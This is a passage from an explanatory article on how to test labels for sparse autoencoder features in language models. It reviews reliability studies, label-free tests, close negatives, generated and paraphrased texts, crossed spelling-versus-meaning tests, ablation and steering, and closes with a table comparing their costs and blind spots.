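A score is also of limited use if it changes when someone repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features per experiment in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in the scores that came from lasting differences between features:

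ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value of 1 means that repeating the test gives each feature the same score. They call values below 0.5 poor. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus:

| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of activating texts | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
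| Labelling model | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection scores hardly depended on how a label was worded, which is reassuring, but they depended heavily on which texts were sampled. The ten features with the best detection scores in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists would. This variation was not visible in the average scores, which on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different corpora.

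A different score on another corpus isn't necessarily an error, since a feature may respond to something common in computer code and rare on Wikipedia. But that doesn't explain a different score on a new sample from the same corpus. The small corpora may have made this problem worse. Each had 10,000 texts of 32 tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would have only about 32 firings to sample from. By comparison, Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.

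Fuzzing was the least reliable score overall in this study, but it agreed best with people's ratings in Paulo and colleagues' work. Both results could be true of different set-ups. If only a quarter of the variation in a score is stable, its correlation with an independent measure can't be much above √0.25, or 0.5. Paulo and colleagues' correlation of 0.69 suggests that their fuzzing scores were much more stable than those in the table.

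The study also compared three types of SAE. The type accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any score, less than the testing choices accounted for together. If a paper reports slightly better labels for a new type of SAE using one corpus and one sample, the improvement may come from the sampling rather than the SAE.

### Testing a feature without a label

A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2026) separate these two causes in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* by testing features without labels. In their main test, a person or a language model sees five short texts, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

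Paulo and Belrose did the human part themselves, for 105 features of SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the texts came from the top tenth of the activation range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30%, which is close to guessing, on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are rough because the people had only three to five questions per feature in that set. Weak judges did much worse, with Llama 3.1 8B right only 27% of the time.

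The features usually got slightly lower interpretability scores from the language models than from the people. Paulo and Belrose take this as a good sign, because a model that relied on patterns people can't see should have done better than the people did.

They also tried a cheaper version without a judge, which checks whether a feature's activating texts have similar vectors. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.78 after they trained the vector model for the task, but at only 0.42 without that training.

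The same study compared these tests with scores that do use labels. Fuzzing scores correlated at 0.77 with the human results, and detection scores at 0.48. The humans had seen no labels, so much of the variation in fuzzing scores must come from how clear each feature's pattern is. A label with a fuzzing score of 0.9 may therefore be no better written than one with 0.7, and may just belong to a feature with a clearer pattern.

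In another version of the test, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the activation range. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, Llama 3.1 70B should have done no better than guessing, which would find the odd text 20% of the time. When four texts came from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth, it found the odd one 51% of the time, so texts that activate a feature strongly often look different from those that activate it weakly.

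The scores still have problems when the label is left out. The test marks the activating tokens in four texts and random tokens in the fifth, so oddly placed marks could sometimes reveal the answer. The test also can't detect confounding. If four texts are about coffee and one is about tax, anyone would pick the tax text, whether the feature responds to coffee or to the letters "coff". A high score shows that the activating texts have something recognizable in common, but people may disagree about what it is.

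### What to compare a score with

Chen recommends treating a score as evidence for a label only if it passes two comparisons on the same texts. The judge must beat the best rule that ignores the label, and when the judge gets another feature's label, its score must drop to that rule's level or below. The shuffled-label comparison also covers clues nobody has thought of, because the texts and marks stay the same.

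Some judges can separate the right labels from shuffled ones. On the web texts cut at random places, Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The best rule that predicted firing at one fixed position for all features scored 0.015. About 0.285 of Jev's score came from choosing the right tokens within texts, so Jev did more than recognize the subject. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. But it did no better than a rule of Chen's that predicted firing at the best position for each feature, chosen using the answers, which is a very demanding comparison.

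These comparisons show whether the label gave the judge useful information, but not whether the label is right. The label "stop" would pass both in a detection test with random texts. It would score 0.995, while a shuffled label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" would score about 0.5 and a rule based on marks would have no marks to use. The test would reveal the 5% precision of "stop" only if it included texts in which "stop" follows other words.

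## How can a label be tested against wider evidence?

A good test uses texts or experiments on which the label could plausibly fail. The choice depends on whether the claim is that the feature fires only on what the label describes, that it fires on everything the label describes, or that it makes the model act on the property.

### Texts that almost fit

If a feature is labelled "starts with S", one can check whether it fires on anything else by trying words that almost fit the label. "Cell" and "psalm" begin with an S sound, "use" has an S in second place, and "little" means much the same as "small". If the feature fired on any of these words, the label would be incomplete.

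Silence on a handful of near misses is weak evidence, though. If a feature stays silent on n independent near misses, its true firing rate on such words could still be as high as this, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 14% for 20 near misses and 3% for 100. Even 14% can matter. If near misses are five times as common in ordinary text as words that fit the label, and the feature fires on every word that fits and on 14% of near misses, about 41% of its firings would fall outside the label.

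Real text can supply hard cases too. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use similarity to find "close negatives", sentences that resemble a feature's activating texts but don't activate it. For a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", "we stop here for lunch" would be a close negative of "we don't stop here". A judge that correctly applied the label "stop" would predict that the feature fires on both sentences, and would be wrong about the one about lunch.

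Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that close negatives are more effective at refuting labels and expose biases in existing labelling methods, whose labels tend to be too broad. Their method refines a label in steps and writes it as several components instead of one phrase. This should help when a feature has more than one trigger, such as "coffee" and "coffin", because a single phrase covering both is likely to be vague.

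Near misses and close negatives reveal opposite mistakes. A label is too narrow if the feature fires on text that doesn't fit it, and too broad if the feature doesn't fire on text that does. Precision and recall are easy to confuse here because they swap depending on whether the label or the feature is treated as the detector. If a feature fires on one in 20 occurrences of "stop", the label "stop" has 5% precision as a predictor of the feature's firing, and the feature has 5% recall as a detector of the word.

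The measure of similarity used to choose test sentences also matters. If a feature for "coff" is labelled "coffee", the sentences closest in meaning to texts about coffee are probably about tea, and the feature doesn't fire on those, which is consistent with the label. Only a search by spelling would find "coffin", where the feature fires even though the label doesn't fit.

A close negative doesn't show whether the label or the feature is at fault. The word "short" fits the label "starts with S" but doesn't activate feature 6510, because the feature has a gap. Changing the label to "starts with S, except 'short'" would make the label more accurate without making the feature more useful.

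### New texts of the same kind

If a label says that a feature activates on tokens starting with a certain letter, a program can list all such tokens and a linear probe can confirm that the model represents the first letter. Recall can then be measured by counting how many of those tokens activate the feature. For most other labels, someone has to supply the test texts. If they write the texts to match the label and the feature doesn't activate, the label may be wrong or the feature may miss cases it should detect.

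Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving the label out:

1. They collect 15 short snippets that activate the feature. Ten have the highest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations.
2. They give the snippets to GPT-4.1 mini, which writes ten new texts of the same kind.
3. They run the model on the new texts and count how many activate the feature.

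The share that do is the feature's sensitivity. The team measured it for 2,061 features of a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, and most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with automatic label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Sensitivity and label scores correlated at only 0.24, so a feature's label score is a poor guide to its sensitivity.

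GPT-4.1 mini might have written bad texts. To check, annotators compared new texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each new text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that did not activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

This is good evidence that the failed texts had the right subject and style. It is weaker evidence for features that respond to spelling, because a person reading for meaning could find two texts alike when only one contains a token ending in "u". A feature for that ending should fire only on that text. High sensitivity can also mislead. If every example of a "coff" feature is about coffee, the new texts will be about coffee too, and the feature will fire on all of them.

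The results also cover only fairly common features that need little context. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the team cut the text to ten tokens on either side. These rules removed 79% of the features sampled from this SAE.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. It was 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The team found the same trend in all seven SAE designs it tested. Absorption, which also gets worse with size, probably explains part of this. But sensitivity also fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs, which have much less absorption, so there may be other causes.

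In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues suspect that some labels were too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a new labelling method, gives two examples of labels that did badly at producing texts that activate the feature. In one, Neuronpedia's label for feature 1943 was about web development instructions, but texts written from it did not activate the feature at all. The new method's label named the programming language Dart and objects such as "package:flutter", and texts written from it activated the feature strongly.

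Neuronpedia's label for feature 31936 was about third-person singular verbs, and texts written from it failed too. According to *SAEExplainer*, the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label may have fitted every example the labelling model received and still been useless for predicting how the feature responds to other text. The paper uses these two cases to illustrate the new method's strengths, so they don't show how common such failures are.

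Writing some texts based on the label and others based on the examples can separate a bad label from a feature with gaps. If the feature activates on the texts based on the examples but not on those based on the label, the label is bad. If it activates on neither set, the feature may have gaps, or it may respond to something nobody has noticed in the examples.

Testing a label for a broad topic requires texts from every part of that topic. *Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features* took randomly chosen features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and had ChatGPT split each feature's concept into five parts and write three phrases for each part. Phrases this varied could show that a feature labelled "weddings" fires on dresses but not on vows, a gap that would go unnoticed if every phrase were about dresses.

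### Rewording a text

A feature whose label names a meaning should keep firing when the wording changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this on TopK SAEs, mainly for layer 8 of GPT-2. They defined a feature's sensitivity as the chance that it still fires after a paraphrase:

S_i = average of P(feature i fires on x′)

The average runs over the texts x that activate the feature, and x′ is a random paraphrase of x.

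Features that fired on at least half of the inputs nearly always survived, with sensitivities between 0.96 and 1.00. Features that fired on 0.5–5% of inputs, which the study calls rare, often dropped out. Their average sensitivity was 0.65 in SAEs that allowed 32 active features, 0.59 with 64 and 0.50 with 128. The total number of features made little difference.

Features drop out more often when the SAE allows more of them to fire. This seems to happen because a TopK SAE keeps only the k highest-scoring features, and scores are closer together lower down the ranking. A feature can therefore drop out when another overtakes it, even if its own score hardly changes. Suppose the last feature to qualify scores 1.02 and the next one 1.01. If a paraphrase lowers the first score by 0.02 and leaves the second unchanged, the first feature switches off.

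The gap at the cutoff was smaller than 0.01 on 10% of inputs when k was 32, and on 54% when k was 128. Paraphrasing the text turned off 94.1% of the active features nearest the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. Huang and colleagues then trained SAEs to keep active features ranked above their closest competing features on paraphrases. This raised the sensitivity of rare features on new texts by 8.8 percentage points, and the SAEs reproduced the model's activity about as well as before.

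Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite: sensitivity rose with the number of active features and fell with the total number of features. Both results could be right, because Tian and colleagues started mainly from a feature's strongest examples, which should be far above any cutoff, while Huang and colleagues included weak activations. The SAEs in the paraphrase study were also much smaller, with 3,072 to 12,288 features.

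Paraphrasing is a fair test only if the label describes a meaning rather than a particular word. A feature for the word "said" should stop activating when "said" is replaced with "remarked". Huang and colleagues accept that some rare features may respond to particular words, so part of the loss they measured may be correct behaviour.

### Is it sadness or "sa"?

When a label might be confusing a spelling with a meaning, one can vary the two separately. Here is an invented example. The top examples of a feature contain "sad", "sadly" and "sadness", and its label is "sadness", but it could also be a feature for words that start with "sa". The test uses four groups of words, and the numbers are the feature's average activations:

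| | Starts with "sa" | Doesn't start with "sa" |
|---|---|---|
| About sadness | 8 ("sad", "sadly") | 1 ("grief", "sorrow") |
| Not about sadness | 7 ("sandwich", "sail") | 0 ("table", "sun") |

Each property's effect is the average difference it makes while the other stays the same:

spelling effect = [(8 − 1) + (7 − 0)] / 2 = 7

meaning effect = [(8 − 7) + (1 − 0)] / 2 = 1

The feature mainly responds to "sa", so "sadness" is the wrong label. The top examples didn't show this because words about sadness activate the feature slightly more strongly than "sandwich" does, which can be enough for them to fill the top of the list.

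The four averages contain more information than the two effects. A feature for the word "sad" alone might average 8 for the first group and 0 for the other three. Both effects would then be 4, which could be misread as the feature responding equally to spelling and sadness in general. The averages show instead that starting with "sa" makes a difference of 8 among words about sadness and none among other words. In the invented example, starting with "sa" makes a difference of 7 in both rows.

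The table includes "sorrow" and "sun" because a feature for any word starting with S would fire on them. The top left group is the hardest to fill, since nearly all suitable words are forms of "sad". A tester can get around this by varying the mood of the sentence instead of the meaning of the word. For example, "sandwich" could appear in both "She left her sandwich untouched after the funeral" and "She shared her sandwich at the picnic".

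Anyone can run this test with the text box on a feature's Neuronpedia page:

1. Write at least five sentences for each group before testing any of them. Keep them similar in length, with the chosen word in a similar position.
2. Enter each sentence and note the activation on the chosen word, counting silence as 0. If the model splits the word into several tokens, use the highest activation among them.
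3. Average each group and calculate the two effects.
4. Post the result as a comment or a better label, so that the next visitor can see it.

With n sentences per group and a standard deviation of s in the activations within each group, the standard error of each effect is s/√n. For five sentences and a standard deviation of 3, that is about 1.3. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a spelling effect of 7, but it could easily produce a meaning effect of 1. Distinguishing a meaning effect of 1 from zero would take about 36 sentences per group.

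Even then, the test wouldn't cover "Sa" with a capital, "sa" in the middle of a word, or triggers that nobody thought of. If the feature didn't fire on "salt", that wouldn't refute the spelling label, because a separate feature for "salt" might have absorbed this one. The tester also chooses how many sentences go into each group, so the results can't show how often each case occurs in ordinary text, which is needed to calculate precision.

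The same table helps in planning tests of more abstract labels, such as reasoning. For example, adding "wait" to ordinary text tests the word without the reasoning, so a matching test has to use text that contains reasoning but not "wait".

### Labels based on the output

These tests all examine what makes a feature fire. To test whether the model acts on the property, one can start by basing the label on the feature's output, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did in 2025. According to Liu and Deng, Gur-Arieh's group used each feature's promoted tokens to improve labels written by a language model. The group left out the corresponding comparison between the encoder and the input vectors because it scored worse. That choice would make labels worse in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where promoted tokens are hardly ever coherent.

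Some features are much easier to describe by their output. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, but those contexts have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

They proposed intervention scoring for labels of this kind. The model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with an intervention on the feature, such as forcing it up. A scorer model then estimates how probable the label is given each text:

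S = average of [log p(label | text with intervention) − log p(label | normal text)]

If the label "reputation" is 20 times as probable given the steered text, that prompt contributes about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. A high score shows that steering leaves recognizable traces of what the label describes, but not that the feature has this effect at its usual strength. A feature that only inserts the word "reputation" might score as well as one that changes what the text is about.

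Liu and Deng predict a feature's effect from the weights alone, then check the prediction with ablation. In several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took 100 features whose top tokens formed a coherent group. They paired each with a feature that fired at the same position and had a direction of similar length, but whose top tokens were not coherent. Ablating the coherent feature had the larger effect on its top token's score in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change in that score was 0.8–7.1 for coherent features and 0.02–0.13 for the others.

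Removing a direction that raises the score of "cold" will lower that score unless later layers compensate, so the experiment mainly shows that they usually don't. It also used the prompt on which each feature fired most strongly, where the effect should be large. But the paired features are a useful control, because they show that removing an arbitrary feature of similar size doesn't have the same effect.

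The weights can also show effects that no list of tokens would. Liu and Deng compare a feature's decoder direction with the weights that help determine which earlier tokens the next layer's attention heads read from. A feature can affect which tokens are read without promoting any recognizable group of words. A label that names a topic would then fail to describe what the feature does, even if the topic fitted every example.

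### Does the model need the feature?

Features that fire on a single word are useful for testing labels because there is little doubt about what the label should be. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for such features among 3.9 million on Neuronpedia, from six models. In GPT-2 Small, only 64% of the automatic labels for these features contained the word itself, though some of the others may have described it in different terms.

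Across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating these features lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of the 208 layers tested, after correction for the number of tests. But the effects on individual words were often small. The score changed by more than 0.1 for 58% of features for numbers, 38% of those for function words such as "of" and 13% of those for ordinary nouns. A fall of 0.1 reduces a word's odds by about 10%, so the model could usually predict a noun almost as well without its feature.

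The selection of features again makes some effect likely, because Cho and colleagues ablated features whose decoder directions were close to the word's own input vector. In GPT-2 and Gemma, that vector also determines the word's output score, so removing the feature lowers the score directly. The later layers' response is more informative. With Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. With Gemma Scope, the damage was more lasting.

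Cho and colleagues attribute this difference to how the SAEs were trained, because the activation function alone did not explain it. Whether a model seems to rely on a feature may therefore depend on who trained the SAE. A label that passes an ablation test in one SAE needs to be tested again in another, even if the wording is identical.

The total damage that ablating a feature does to a model's predictions is poor evidence for the feature's label. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by this damage and then looked for the same features in SAEs they had trained from different random starting values. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

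They trace this to a few extremely large activations, which make the model's activity vary mostly along one direction. A TopK SAE can copy that direction with several features whose other parts cancel out. For example, suppose two features contribute (1, 3) and (1, −3), where the first number is the part along the dominant direction. Together they make (2, 0). Ablating the first feature leaves (1, −3), so the second number is now −3 instead of 0. The model's predictions get worse because of this large error, not because they depended on what the feature's label describes.

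When Delisle and Tan excluded the dominant direction from the SAE's training, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models had a match. The two Gemma 2 models they tested didn't have the problem to begin with. In other models, a researcher should check whether ablating the feature changes the specific output expected from its label, and whether ablating comparable features leaves that output unchanged.

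Testing thousands of features also produces false positives by chance. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, proposes a correction that lets researchers stop collecting data whenever they like. Each feature gets an e-value, a measure of evidence that is at most 1 on average if the feature isn't necessary. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below α among N features, the researcher accepts the largest group of k features in which every e-value is at least:

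N / (αk)

With 1,000 features and α = 0.05, a single feature would need an e-value of 20,000, while each feature in a group of 100 would need only 200. This limits errors due to chance, but it doesn't help if an ablation has a real effect for a reason unrelated to the label.

### When steering confirms the wrong thing

Ronge and colleagues adopt a strict standard for when a feature represents a concept. The feature must activate reliably when the concept appears in the input, and changing the feature must change the concept's role in the output. For example, an addition feature should fire whenever the model adds, and removing it should leave the model unable to add.

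Steering often seems to satisfy the second requirement, but because its effects depend on the layer, the strength and the context, a success is also easy to find. Someone who tries ten strengths on five prompts runs 50 tests. If each test independently had a 5% chance of producing a convincing result by luck, at least one would do so 92% of the time. Using other features to choose the strength beforehand, and then reporting the results for every prompt, would remove most of this problem.

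A reliable effect can still support the wrong label. Templeton and colleagues set a feature they called "transit infrastructure" to five times its maximum activation and asked Claude for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. Its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". The new answer fits their label, but it fits "bridges" just as well. A feature that only promoted the word "bridge" could have had the same effect.

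Testing whether a feature represents a concept or just a word requires an effect that the word alone would be unlikely to produce. Suppose someone raises the activation of the invented "sa" feature and asks the model for a story. If the feature represents sadness, the plot should become gloomier, even if the model were kept from using "sad" and related words. If it represents "sa", the story might stay cheerful but use more words like "sandwich" and "sailor". Raising the activation of random features by the same amount would show how much of either change comes from disturbing the model at all.

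### Which test to use

The tests differ in cost, and each misses something that another can catch:

| Test | What it takes | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and promoted tokens | No texts and no judge | An effect that doesn't match the label | Effects that arise in later layers |
| Crossed sentences | 20 or more sentences written by hand | Spelling mistaken for meaning | Triggers nobody thought of |
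| Close negatives | A search of stored texts and a judge model | Labels that are too broad | Properties that always occur together in those texts |
| New texts based on examples | One request to a language model and ten short texts | Features with gaps | Wrong labels for features without gaps |
| Paraphrases | Rewrites of many activating texts | Features that depend on wording | Topics mistaken for more specific meanings |
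| Ablation | Two runs of the model per prompt, plus comparison features | Features the model doesn't use | Features for which the model has a backup |
| Steering and intervention scoring | Generated texts at several strengths, usually with a judge | Labels that don't match the effect | Words mistaken for concepts |

For a single feature on Neuronpedia, reading the promoted tokens and then trying crossed sentences is a sensible start, since neither requires code. Steering is worth the extra effort if someone plans to use the feature to change the model's behaviour. Someone who only wants to find texts about a topic would learn more from close negatives and new texts.

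Crossed sentences are harder to use for thousands of features, because someone has to think of a rival explanation for each label. Close negatives and new texts are easier to automate because they don't require this. Asking several people to label the same feature doesn't replace any of these tests, because people who all read the same examples can all make the same mistake.
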